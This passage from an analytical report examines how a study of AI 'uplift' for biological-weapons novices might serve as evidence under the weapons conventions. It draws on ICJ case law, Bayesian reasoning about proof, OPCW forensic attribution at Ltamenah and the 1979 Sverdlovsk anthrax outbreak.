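Finally, a state breaks the duty only if genocide occurs. If a state ignores a serious risk and no genocide follows, the Court would not hold it responsible afterwards. The Court relied on the International Law Commission's general rule that a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event occurs.

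The evidence against Serbia was far more specific than an uplift estimate. Serbia's leaders had information about a particular army, town and group of victims, whereas A's study concerns unnamed novices who might one day attempt something. Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serb forces than any other party to the Genocide Convention, and its leaders knew how deeply the Serbs and Muslims around Srebrenica hated each other. On 14 July 1995, during the killings, the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, met Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević. Bildt expressed serious concern and pressed him to get humanitarian agencies access to the people of Srebrenica and the prisoners. The Court concluded that Serbia's authorities "could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk".

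On 19 November 2026, the Court found another failure to prevent genocide, in The Gambia's case against Myanmar. The finding concerned people who acted alongside Myanmar's security forces in 2017, according to *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, a page by the IIMM, a UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar. The Court also found that Myanmar itself had committed genocide, so in this case too, the genocide had already happened.

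### The 2025 opinion on due diligence and science

The 2007 judgment contains little about statistical or scientific evidence. The Court discussed such evidence more in July 2025, in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (United Nations, 2025), an advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly. The opinion partly concerns states' duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. That duty comes from customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty.

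The Court described this obligation as a duty of due diligence, which means taking the care that can reasonably be expected of a state in its circumstances. Whether an activity creates a risk of significant harm depends on both the probability and the severity of the harm. The more probable and serious the harm, the more a state has to do. Suppose a country faces a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that would kill a million people, and a new model triples that chance. The increase amounts to 200 additional deaths a year on average, which is hard to dismiss, even though an attack is still very unlikely and might not be a "serious risk" if only probability counted. The Court did not set a numerical threshold for significant risk.

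The Court says scientific information "may provide the necessary evidence to assess the probability and seriousness" of harm. New knowledge can make the standard stricter over time. States must actively seek this information, although the Court expects less of states that lack the resources. If an activity may cause significant harm, the state should assess the risk beforehand.

This reasoning would make uplift studies relevant, because they help to estimate a probability. It would also allow A to complain, regardless of any particular study's result, if B is a rich country with a large AI industry and never assessed whether its companies' models could help weapons makers.

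The evidence also does not have to be conclusive. The Court held that states should not delay prevention because of scientific uncertainty, and it agreed with an earlier tribunal that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". Even a small or statistically inconclusive trial might be such an indication. B would not have to ban the model whenever such a trial appeared. It might be enough to have experts examine the trial, require further tests and explain why it did or did not act.

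B could not avoid responsibility just by showing that a private company made the model. According to the Court, due diligence includes regulating private actors, and failing to regulate them is the state's own failure, so A would not have to prove that the company acted on the government's behalf.

### How far the two rulings apply to Article IV

Neither ruling binds the states that would judge a complaint under the BWC. In 2007 the Court also warned that what a duty to prevent requires varies with the treaty's wording and the acts in question, and that it was not setting a rule for every such treaty. Yet in 2025 it quoted the 2007 judgment when explaining due diligence in environmental law, so it evidently thinks some of the reasoning applies more widely.

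The most transferable part is that a state must make an effort but need not succeed. No government can stop every private person from making a biological weapon, and a duty to take "necessary measures" does not seem to require it to. It is also reasonable to ask what the state knew or should have known, since it can hardly take measures against a danger that nobody could have foreseen. An uplift study would help answer that question for the period after its publication.

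The requirement that the event occur is less certain to apply to Article IV. B can argue that it has not breached the article unless somebody under its jurisdiction made or acquired a biological weapon, because Article IV uses the word "prevent" and the Commission's rule about preventing an event is a general one. A can reply that Article IV specifically requires states to take measures. A state with no law against private biological weapons would surely be failing to "prohibit" them, even if nobody had tried to make one.

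A has the better argument about missing laws, but its argument is weaker for a missing chatbot safeguard, which fits more naturally under "prevent". The Court held in its climate opinion that the duty to prevent can apply before any harm occurs, and that responsibility does not generally depend on proof of damage. But the opinion does not settle the point, because the Court did not withdraw the 2007 rule and had already found that greenhouse gases were causing significant harm.

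Article IV refers to "necessary" measures, which raises a further difficulty for A. Deciding whether B should have required a filter would require comparing the model with and without it, which A's study did not do. If the filter cut the success rate from 6 in 100 to 2 in 100, it would remove the whole uplift, and A could make a good case that it was necessary. If the rate fell only to 5 in 100, B could reasonably argue that the benefit was too small to justify blocking legitimate research. A could still cite the 2007 judgment, in which the Court asked only whether a measure might have contributed to prevention.

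B will also rely on its freedom to choose its methods. Smith and colleagues note that national measures under the BWC can take many forms, including legislation, regulations, codes of conduct and good practices. B might have criminal laws, laboratory inspections and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and argue that these prevent weapons more effectively than rules for chatbots. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Previous Agreements, Understandings and Proposals on Enhancing National Implementation* (2007) summarises the additional understandings about Article IV reached at review conferences, but states have never agreed on a standard for releasing AI models. In the climate opinion, the Court accepted that states have some discretion but did not let this excuse doing too little. By analogy, B can choose between reasonable measures, but it should be able to explain why those it chose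 are adequate for the risk.

A will find it hardest to answer the objection that nobody has agreed how much risk is acceptable. Under the Paris Agreement, states have a common goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C, and the Court held that their national plans, taken together, must be capable of achieving it. The BWC has no equivalent. If A calls a threefold increase unacceptable and B calls a 94 percent failure rate reassuring, the treaty provides no way to choose between them. AI companies' thresholds are of limited help because the companies wrote them for their own decisions and can change them.

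The science on uplift is also much less settled than the science on climate change. The Court called the risk to the climate "indisputably established", relying on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and held states to a strict standard partly for that reason. Even the largest laboratory trial of uplift left open whether AI helps novices at all. Results like this can justify a duty to investigate further and take inexpensive precautions, but they are much weaker grounds for holding that B had to forbid the release.

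### The two charges against State B

The study would be relevant to A's charge that B failed to prevent others from acquiring weapons from the date the study appeared. If B's government then ignored it, A could argue that B disregarded a plausible risk. B would have a good answer if it had promptly examined the result and required the company to strengthen its filters. If users had already downloaded the model, B could do much less, and A would have to show that B should have recognised the risk before the release. Other studies from that time might help A show this, but A's study would not.

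The study lacks the rest of the evidence A would need for this charge. It does not describe B's laws, what regulators asked the company to do, or how well the existing safeguards work, and it does not show that anyone in B tried to make a weapon. A could find some of this in public documents, such as B's legislation and the company's safety reports. Even then, A would be asking other states to accept a reading of Article IV that no court has confirmed.

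B's military laboratory is accused of using the model in a weapons programme, but the study does not help to show that the programme exists. Orders for suspicious equipment, unexplained stocks of a germ or instructions to the laboratory's staff would be evidence of what B was doing and why. The laboratory's conversations with the model, if discovered, might also be strong evidence because they would show what its staff wanted to make.

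| Obligation | Facts required | What uplift evidence could add |
|---|---|---|
| Not to develop or possess weapons (BWC Article I; CWC Articles I and II) | The state had or was developing a germ, toxin, chemical or weapon without a permitted purpose | Almost nothing, except to answer a claim that the state lacked the skills |
| Not to transfer weapons (BWC Article III; CWC Article I) | The state passed a banned item to someone else | Nothing, since a general-purpose model is not a banned item |
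| Not to assist others (BWC Article III; CWC Article I) | The state itself gave help, probably knowing of the weapons activity | Whether the help made a difference; not knowledge of a particular programme |
| To prohibit and prevent weapons (BWC Article IV) | The state failed to take a necessary measure against a risk it knew or should have known about; possibly also that someone under its jurisdiction made or acquired a weapon | Notice of a risk, part of an estimate of its size and, if the study tests safeguards, whether a measure was necessary |
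| To control chemicals and prohibit private violations (CWC Articles VI and VII) | The state's laws or controls were missing or inadequate | Some support for stricter controls; nothing on what the existing law contains |

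## From a probability about attackers to a finding about a state

State A's study estimates the chance that a novice completes a task. Before finding that State B has a weapons programme, other governments would have to judge a different probability: the chance that the programme exists, given the evidence. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, shows how evidence should change that judgment. Its simplest version works with odds:

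*odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence*

A probability of 5 percent, for example, equals odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if B has a programme, divided by its probability if B has none.

### The odds that State B has a programme

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a diplomat from a neutral state starts with a 5 percent probability that B's military laboratory is running a weapons programme, and then reads A's study. The researchers ran the study because a company released a model. They would have been about as likely to run it and get the same result whether or not B had a programme. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the diplomat should stay at 5 percent. Perhaps rumours about B made someone slightly keener to fund the research, so the study was a little more likely to exist if the rumours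 were true. If that raised the likelihood ratio to 1.2, the probability would rise to 5.9 percent.

A procurement record could raise the probability much more. Suppose A shows that the laboratory used a front company to buy equipment for which it had no declared need. If a laboratory with a weapons programme would almost certainly leave such a record, and 1 in 20 laboratories without one would too, the likelihood ratio is 20. The odds become 20 to 19, a probability of 51 percent.

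A could misread both pieces of evidence in ways that sound convincing. It might multiply the odds of a programme by 3, the risk ratio from its study, and announce a 14 percent chance of a programme. But that ratio compares novices who have the model with novices who do not, and does not show how B's laboratory would look with and without a programme. Only 5 percent of innocent laboratories would leave the procurement record, but concluding that this laboratory is therefore 95 percent likely to be guilty ignores how unlikely a programme was to begin with. This error is called the prosecutor's fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) traces it and several other errors through real trials.

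The starting probability is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody has an agreed way to choose it. B's allies might start at 1 percent and A's at 20 percent:

| Starting probability | After the study (ratio 1.2) | After the procurement record (ratio 20) | After two independent records of that strength (ratio 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 17% | 80% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 51% | 95% |
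| 20% | 23% | 83% | 99% |

Two governments can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same procurement record even if both reason well. Different starting points can also be unfair. In criminal trials, the presumption of innocence calls for a very low initial probability of guilt, and if some defendants start with a higher one because of the group they belong to, they will be convicted more easily on the same evidence. A state with few friends would be in that position. The last column assumes that the two records are independent. If both came from the same informer, the second would add little.

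An uplift study would be stronger evidence of a weapons programme if B's military had commissioned it in secret. Suppose 40 percent of states with a weapons programme would test a model this way, and 10 percent of states without one would do so for defensive reasons. The likelihood ratio is then 4, which raises the probability that B has a programme from 5 percent to 17 percent. That increase comes from B's decision to run the study. The result would become evidence if B acted on it. If the test showed that the model helped people to produce a dangerous germ, a defensive laboratory would have good reason to warn the company, while a weapons laboratory would have good reason to keep quiet and give its staff the model.

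Under the usual probabilistic definition, evidence with a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 is irrelevant. The Encyclopedia describes a case that is awkward for this definition, in which a man accused of murder drove into a small town shortly before the killing. The prosecution thinks he came to commit the murder, and he says he came to visit his mother. The drive is equally likely on either story, yet any judge would want to hear about it, because the man could not have committed the murder without being in town. The standard reply is that evidence can be relevant to one step in a case while leaving the final question open. A study of trained scientists could be relevant in this way to whether B was able to make a weapon.

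### Statistics about a group as proof against one member

Many lawyers and philosophers think that statistics alone should not decide a case, even when they make guilt probable. In one well-known example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. There are no tickets and no witnesses, and the organisers sue one spectator at random. The chance that this person did not pay is 50.1 percent. That just meets the civil standard of "more likely than not", but it would be odd if the organisers won. In another example, a bus runs down a colour-blind woman in a town where the Blue Bus company owns 80 percent of the buses. Most people would not hold the company liable on that figure alone.

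This is puzzling because courts readily accept other fallible evidence. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare evidence that a company owns 70 percent of the buses with testimony from an eyewitness who identifies buses correctly 70 percent of the time. A court would normally accept the testimony but reject the market share, although each leaves a 30 percent chance of error.

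The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that proof against an individual needs a causal connection to the fact in dispute. The witness names Blue Bus because of the bus she saw, whereas the company's market share would have been the same if another company's bus had hit the woman. Enoch and colleagues start from a related idea that philosophers call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. Someone who is sure their lottery ticket lost only because the odds were a million to one would have been just as sure if it had won, while someone who checked the winning numbers in the newspaper would probably have noticed the win.

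A's study fails both tests. B's laboratory had no part in causing the study's result, and anyone who inferred a weapons programme from that result would have done so even if the laboratory made only vaccines. The procurement record does better because it probably would not exist without a programme.

Enoch and colleagues distrust bare statistics because of their effect on incentives, and do not think the law should care about sensitivity for its own sake. If the rodeo's organisers could win against any spectator by citing the attendance figures, buying a ticket would give a spectator no protection. This argument seems even stronger for weapons treaties, which are supposed to give states a reason for restraint. If other governments were ready to condemn B because of how much a chatbot helps novices, B could not avoid condemnation by keeping its laboratory peaceful.

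The legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers a test called safety, which a finding passes, roughly, if it could not easily have been wrong. *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (Enoch and Spectre 2019) defends sensitivity against him. The choice of test makes no difference to B, because a finding against it based on A's study alone could very easily be wrong and so would fail the safety test too.

Defenders of probabilistic proof reply that accuracy matters more than the type of evidence. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, argues that a court with no preference between the two sides should find against Blue Bus, since 80 percent is well over half. Eyewitnesses are often unreliable too, and their error rate is usually unknown. Courts also treat statistical evidence inconsistently. In a 1980 Michigan case, a court ruled against the rental company Hertz because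 the company owned 90 percent of the yellow trucks with its logo. Some American appeal courts have held that a DNA match from a database search can be enough to convict without other evidence.

Hunt and Mostyn (2019) take a more modest position in defending two English family court judgments whose use of probability the Court of Appeal had criticised. They argue that the laws of probability help judges avoid contradicting themselves. They do not claim that a judge who does the calculation will necessarily find the facts well, or that a good judge has to do it.

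State A would gain little even if the defenders were right. The Blue Bus figure makes it 80 percent likely that the company is responsible, while A's study leaves the probability of a programme at about 5 percent. To match the Blue Bus case, A would need to know that most states like B have secret programmes, and it would have to decide which states are like B. B might have military biology laboratories, a large AI industry and a record of always welcoming inspectors, and the share of states with weapons programmes could be very different in each of those groups. Statisticians call this the reference class problem, and it has no general solution.

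### After an attack: the share of successes due to AI

Statistics about groups are more useful once a harm has happened and the dispute is about its cause. American courts often face such disputes when someone with cancer sues the maker of a chemical. Suppose people who worked with the chemical get the cancer three times as often as other people. Of every three cases among these workers, one would have occurred anyway and two are extra. If the risk ratio is R, the extra share is 1 − 1/R, which exceeds one half when R exceeds 2. Many courts have therefore treated a doubling of the risk as the threshold for finding that the chemical more likely than not caused the plaintiff's illness.

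The same formula could apply if someone in State B used the model and carried out a biological attack. A's risk ratio of 3 would suggest that two thirds of successes among people with the model are due to it. The pooled estimate of 1.42, which Hong and colleagues calculated for a typical laboratory task, gives about 30 percent. The upper end of their interval, 2.62, gives 62 percent. The lower end, 0.74, gives none, because at that ratio AI would reduce the number of successes. A court applying only a more-likely-than-not standard could therefore decide either way, depending on which value in the interval it used.

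These shares also depend on what counts as a success. If AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.2 at each of five independent steps, it multiplies the chance of completing the project by 2.5. It then accounts for 17 percent of successes at any single step but 60 percent of completed projects. The formula assumes that the attacker used the model. If half of all would-be attackers use it and investigators do not know whether this one did, the 30 percent share falls to 17 percent.

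The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised a deeper objection in 1988, that the number of cases an exposure caused can be larger than the number of extra cases. In A's figures, 2 out of 100 novices succeed without the model and 6 succeed with it. If the same 2 people would have succeeded either way, the model made the difference for 4 of the 6. But if the model gives those 2 people bad advice and they fail, all 6 who succeed with it would have failed without it. The study would produce the same two success rates in either case, so it can establish only that the model made the difference for at least two thirds of the people who succeeded with it.

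An exposure can also make something happen sooner than it otherwise would have, much as the AI group in the laboratory trial grew cells sooner. If an attacker would eventually have succeeded without the model, the model does not increase the number of successes in the long run, but it is part of the reason the attack happened when it did.

This objection weakens B's position as well as A's. At a ratio of 1.42, the chance that the company's model made a difference to the attack is at least 30 percent and could be much higher, so B cannot claim a 70 percent chance that it made none. The attacker's conversations with the model, if investigators could get them, would be far better evidence than any ratio. But even if they proved that the model contributed to the attack, A would still have to show that B's government had failed in its duty to prevent it.

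### How certain the International Court of Justice has to be

Complaints under the two weapons treaties do not normally reach the International Court of Justice, but its judgments are the fullest guide to how much proof a charge against a state requires. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, Britain sued Albania after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The Court accepted that a state can rarely get direct evidence from inside another state's territory, and allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts who visited the coast concluded that its lookouts should have noticed anyone laying mines. The Court inferred from this that Albania had known about the mines, and held it responsible for failing to warn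 the ships.

The Court also required that inferences leave "no room for reasonable doubt", and held that a state's control over its territory does not by itself prove that it knew what happened there. Britain had also suggested that Yugoslavia laid the mines with Albania's connivance, but the Court answered that such a grave charge required more certainty than the evidence provided.

A is in much the same position as Britain in *Corfu Channel*, because it cannot see inside B's laboratory. It could try to build a case, on the Court's reasoning there, from procurement records, satellite images and the movements of scientists. The Court gives special weight to "a series of facts linked together and leading logically to a single conclusion". A's study would not belong in that series, because it is consistent with every account of what the laboratory is doing.

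In the Bosnian Genocide case of 2007, the Court held that charges of exceptional gravity require evidence that is "fully conclusive". For the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation, which sounds slightly less strict. It did not quantify either standard.

In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the latest test of these rules, the International Court of Justice found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. AFP's *Myanmar guilty of genocide against Rohingya, says top UN court* (2026) describes this as the first such finding against a state in the Court's 80 years. The judges split 9 to 6, mainly over the proof of Myanmar's intent. In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Marko Milanovic notes that the majority kept the "fully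 conclusive" standard although Judge Charlesworth had invited the Court to reconsider it. He thinks this standard is indistinguishable in practice from proof beyond reasonable doubt. He sees only one clear departure from earlier judgments, which concerns the duty to prevent genocide.

When the Court has to infer genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct, that intent must be the only reasonable inference. According to Just Security's *Proving Genocide*, this test is equivalent to the standard of proof, because the evidence is fully convincing only if no other reasonable inference remains. But genocide need not have been the state's only aim. Klamberg (2026) argues in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that courts need a method for testing whether the evidence supports each alternative explanation and whether that explanation excludes the unlawful intent.

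Both questions would be useful in the dispute between A and B. B might explain the procurement record by saying the equipment was for making vaccines. Other governments could ask whether the laboratory makes any vaccines. Even if it does, the building could also house a weapons programme.

### Why graver charges need stronger proof

The usual justification is based on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If wrongly condemning a state is nine times as bad as wrongly clearing it, a body that wants to minimise expected harm should condemn only when it is more than 90 percent sure. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. The diplomat who started at 5 percent would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 171 to reach 90 percent.

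Grave wrongs are rare and so need more evidence, but the diplomat's starting probability already accounts for that rarity. A body that also raised its standard of proof for this reason would count the same fact twice.

Critics object that the Court's rules protect guilty states. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026), published before the Myanmar judgment, argues that the standard of proof and the test for inferences make findings of genocide rare by design. Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, reports that critics consider genocide nearly impossible to prove under these rules. He also warns that the debate tends to conflate separate questions, including how sure the judges must be and what they may infer from conduct.

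The argument that graver charges need a higher threshold because a wrongful finding does more harm also has a weakness. The graver the charge, the worse it usually is to miss a real violation. If overlooking a biological weapons programme would be as disastrous as condemning an innocent state, the threshold goes back to 50 percent, however serious the charge. This objection is most persuasive when the accuser wants something that does an innocent state little harm, such as an inspection, and much less persuasive for sanctions or the use of force.

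The Myanmar judgment may have moved somewhat towards the critics' position. The joint dissent complained that the majority had kept the strict standard in name but undermined it in practice. In EJIL: Talk!, Milanovic finds this description partly accurate but thinks the majority's approach was legitimate on the whole. The Court also relied on a UN fact-finding mission that had asked only whether there were "reasonable grounds to believe" its findings, a standard OPCW investigators also use. The Court treated the mission's conclusions with some caution because of this, but considered its methods rigorous.

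A more flexible Court would help an accuser with many pieces of imperfect evidence about a particular place and its people, but A has one study, of people with no connection to B's laboratory. Milanovic believes that the "fully conclusive" standard also covers war crimes and crimes against humanity, so a charge of secretly developing biological weapons would probably have to meet it too. The charge that B failed to regulate a chatbot company is less grave and might need less proof.

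## Statistical evidence in past chemical and biological weapons cases

Investigators of chemical and biological attacks already reason with probabilities, although they seldom attach a number to their conclusions. The best documented example is the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, created after member states decided in June 2018 that the OPCW should identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. In its first report (OPCW, 2020), the team sought to identify who was responsible for three attacks in March 2017 on Ltamenah, a village outside government control. An earlier OPCW mission had found that the attackers probably used sarin, a nerve agent, on 24 and 30 March, and chlorine on 25 March.

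### The investigation at Ltamenah

The team could establish facts, but it could not rule that Syria had broken the Chemical Weapons Convention. That was up to the OPCW's Executive Council and Conference, and the UN. The Council issued its decision against Syria three months after the report.

The team would name a perpetrator only if it had "reasonable grounds", meaning enough reliable information for "an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe" that the person or government was involved. It considered this standard close to "reasonable suspicion", and noted that the International Criminal Court needs reasonable grounds to issue an arrest warrant. The International Court of Justice is much stricter and requires "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges. But the team was more certain than its own standard required. It described its conclusions as "the only ones that could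 reasonably be reached", which resembles that court's test for inferring genocidal intent.

The team first considered whether an aircraft had dropped the weapons, or whether someone had launched them from the ground or carried them to the site. Syria's government alleged that its enemies faked such attacks to discredit it, so the team also considered whether someone had set off a conventional weapon and added chemicals afterwards.

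Some of the evidence could not distinguish between these explanations. On 24 March the light wind and cold morning air suited a sarin attack, but anyone faking an attack could have picked the same morning. The crater was consistent with a chemical bomb, which carries only a small explosive charge, but also with a small charge set off on the ground. These facts therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1 for an air attack against a fake.

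Other evidence distinguished much better between a Syrian attack and a faked one. After the attack of 30 March, investigators obtained two filling plugs, the parts that close a bomb after loading. The plugs were intact and hard to open, and laboratories found chemicals associated with sarin inside. Someone faking the evidence could easily have splashed sarin on scrap metal, but getting it into a closed plug would have been far harder. Specialists thought the remnants had "more than likely" come from an M4000, a chemical bomb that only Syria built. Flight data and a local network of aircraft spotters placed a Syrian Su-22 jet over the village at about the time of the attack, and nobody else flew that type in the area.

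The sarin also pointed to Syria. Syria's military made sarin by mixing an ingredient called DF with other chemicals shortly before use, and the OPCW had samples of DF from the Syrian stockpile. A laboratory made sarin from two of those samples and from DF of its own. The by-products in this sarin strongly correlated with the chemicals from Ltamenah. The team also asked whether an armed group could have obtained some of Syria's sarin or bombs, but found no information to support this, and Syria insisted that it had always fully controlled its stockpile.

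The team then reasoned that to fake the attack, an armed group would have needed parts of the right bomb, contaminated with the right kind of sarin, and would have had to use them just as a Syrian jet flew over. An old Syrian test range was one possible source of the parts, but the team learned that Syria had tested the M4000 with sulfur mustard, not sarin. The report adds that the attack of 24 March received almost no publicity, which would be odd if someone had faked it for propaganda. This argument is weaker than the chemical evidence, because a faked attack could also have failed to attract publicity.

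Many of these facts arguably depended on the same local people. OPCW staff could not visit Ltamenah, and they received a key bomb fragment from the first attack almost eleven months later. The team relied on videos and interviews to trace who had held it in the meantime. If the local people had lied, several pieces of evidence would have been unreliable at once. The flight data and the residue inside the plugs are valuable partly because they would have been much harder to fake.

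The evidence about chlorine was weaker, since chlorine has many ordinary uses and no single chemical proves that somebody released the gas. The team relied more on a cylinder that had gone through the roof of the village hospital. The cylinder was about 38 cm wide, and the hole was at least 50 cm. Three examiners compared films of a cylinder inside the hospital with films of one outside, and found it "extremely more probable" that they were the same object than two different ones. That conclusion depends on a starting probability as well as on the films, so it isn't quite a likelihood ratio.

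The team could not establish who had given the orders, or whether a particular elite unit had taken part in the chlorine attack. It also could not obtain the cylinder for testing. Syria refused to cooperate, but the team did not treat the refusal as evidence against Syria. The full analysis of the sarin is in a classified annex available to all member states but not to the public, so outsiders cannot check some of the most important evidence.

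*Chemical Forensics* (2026), a report by a working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, summarises later cases. After chlorine cylinders landed on buildings in Douma in 2018, an expert ran almost 80,000 simulations of how they could have fallen. In Marea, where attackers used sulfur mustard in 2015, impurities showed that the mustard was made by an improvised method. The investigating team therefore thought it extremely unlikely that it came from a state's stockpile.

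### How a likelihood ratio for a chemical match is built

To find out where the sarin in a sample came from, forensic chemists study everything else in the sample. No chemical is completely pure, and the leftover ingredients, by-products and traces of packaging form a profile. Chemists can use this profile to investigate whether two samples have a common origin and which ingredients and method the makers used. In one set of studies, researchers used statistical models to distinguish 11 ways of making sulfur mustard.

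Suppose attackers use the same nerve agent at two sites, and the impurities in the samples match. The samples may share a source, or the match may be a coincidence. In an example from the OPCW working group's annex on statistics, the findings are 99 percent probable if the samples have a common origin and 0.2 percent probable if they do not. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.002, or 495. Investigators who previously thought a common origin 75 percent likely would then be 99.93 percent sure of it.

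The second probability, 0.2 percent, is harder to obtain because it requires knowing how often unrelated samples match by chance. One method reduces each comparison to a score for how different two profiles are. Scientists calculate scores for many pairs known to have a common origin and many pairs known not to. They turn each set of scores into a smooth curve showing how frequent each score is. For a new pair, they read the height of both curves at its score. In the annex's illustration, a score of 3 has a height of 0.151 on the common-origin curve and 0.004 on the other, so the likelihood ratio is about 38.

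This method ignores how rare a profile is. Two samples that share a very unusual impurity are better evidence of a common origin than two that share impurities found in almost every batch, but both pairs could get the same score. Methods that model each impurity separately can take rarity into account, though they need much more data.

Even a strong match may link a sample to a large batch rather than to a person. In the annex's example, petrol from an arson scene matches petrol at a filling station. The suspect may have bought petrol there, but the sample would also match petrol that anyone else bought from the same tank. Similarly, the chemistry in Ltamenah linked the sarin to Syria's production methods, but the team needed evidence about the aircraft and the bomb parts to link the attack to Syria's air force.

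The working group warns mainly about small sets of reference samples. Such samples are scarce because chemical attacks are rare, the agents are dangerous to handle, and governments are reluctant to share data on how to make them. In a hypothetical case, scientists compare 50 independent pairs of unrelated samples and find no chance matches. The true rate of chance matches could still be as high as 5.8 percent, which would make the likelihood ratio 17, not 495. To support a rate as low as 0.2 percent, they would need about 1,500 such pairs without a match.

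| Probability of a common origin before the comparison | Likelihood ratio 17 | Likelihood ratio 38 | Likelihood ratio 495 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 28% | 83% |
| 5% | 47% | 67% | 96% |
| 75% | 98% | 99.1% | 99.93% |

The uncertainty matters a great deal to someone who started out doubtful, as many governments would in a treaty dispute, but hardly at all to someone who was already fairly sure. The OPCW group concludes that with too few reference samples, an expert may be able to say only that two profiles are consistent with a common origin, not how strong the evidence is. It recommends a shared database, with measures to hide which laboratory supplied the data. It also suggests filling gaps with computer-predicted profiles, as long as the database labels them and scientists try to validate them.

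The group also recommends that the OPCW's laboratory and its partner laboratories agree on how to report forensic results, including the level of confidence. In the Ltamenah report, the team wrote that the sarin profiles strongly correlated and that nobody except Syria was known to have made sarin of this type, but it gave no likelihood ratio. The statement about Syria, like the 0.2 percent, gives a reason to think a coincidence unlikely, but it is only as reliable as the team's knowledge of other countries' secret programmes.

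### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 64 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock there, and the city also had a military microbiology facility, Compound 19. The United States came to believe that the facility had released anthrax into the air and that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

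Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, follow the dispute through declassified American documents. In October 1979 the CIA had only rumours, which it considered insufficient. Analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. By about 1980 the agency called its evidence circumstantial but "compelling". In March 1980 the Soviet news agency TASS replied with the article "A Germ of Lying", which accused Washington of stirring up the arms race.

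One of the Americans' arguments rested on a mistaken probability. People went on dying for nearly two months, and analysts thought inhaled anthrax killed too quickly to explain this, so they supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from animals infected by the cloud. Researchers later rediscovered studies from the 1950s showing that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms, which meant the late deaths had never been strong evidence against a single release into the air.

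The CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to review its evidence, and he was unconvinced. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States and described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, the form people get from eating infected meat. Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible", and told a Senate hearing the following year that the evidence supported it. He was wrong about the cause, but he had kept asking the Soviet government to let independent scientists visit the city.

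Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues finally went to Sverdlovsk in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the epidemic from gravestones, interviews with relatives, notes from 42 autopsies, and a list of the dead that the government had used to compensate families. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), they identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

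"The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979" maps the probable daytime locations, in the first week of April, of the 66 patients whose home and workplace were both known. Of these, 57 were in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19, a military facility, to the southern edge of the city. Three others worked outside the strip but lived in it, which brought the total to 60. Counting those three at their homes slightly favoured the hypothesis that the anthrax came from Compound 19, but the pattern is obvious without them.

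Five men who normally lived and worked elsewhere helped to fix the date, because they had attended military reserve classes at a base inside the strip that began on Monday 2 April. The earliest known onset of illness was on 4 April. Between those dates the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, and for the rest of the month it did so in fewer than 2 percent of the weather reports. Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, including one 50 km from Compound 19.

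The likelihood ratio between a laboratory leak and contaminated meat would plainly have been so large that Meselson and colleagues did not need to calculate it. An escape of anthrax from the military laboratory at Compound 19 on 2 April would explain why the victims were concentrated in a strip running downwind from it that day. Contaminated meat would explain the pattern only if its buyers happened to be concentrated in the same strip. The autopsies also showed the damage typical of inhaled anthrax. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* quotes Meselson as saying, "This is definitive proof."

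The study proved where the anthrax came from, but not what the facility was making it for. Wampler and Blanton report that Meselson put the release at no more than a gram, which could have come from the defensive research that the treaty allows. American analysts thought it must have been pounds, which would suggest production for weapons.

Insiders supplied the evidence of purpose. Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In 1992, as Russia's president, he admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty and that the outbreak had begun with a military accident. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. He told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

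Russia's defence ministry continued to deny responsibility for the outbreak. In 1998 one of its generals, Valentin Yevstigneyev, said in a newspaper interview that he had used a computer model to test three explanations: an accident at the institute, a natural epidemic, and sabotage meant to discredit the institute. He said sabotage scored highest. He did not explain the model's data or assumptions, so readers could not check the result, and it deserved very little weight.

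### Yellow rain

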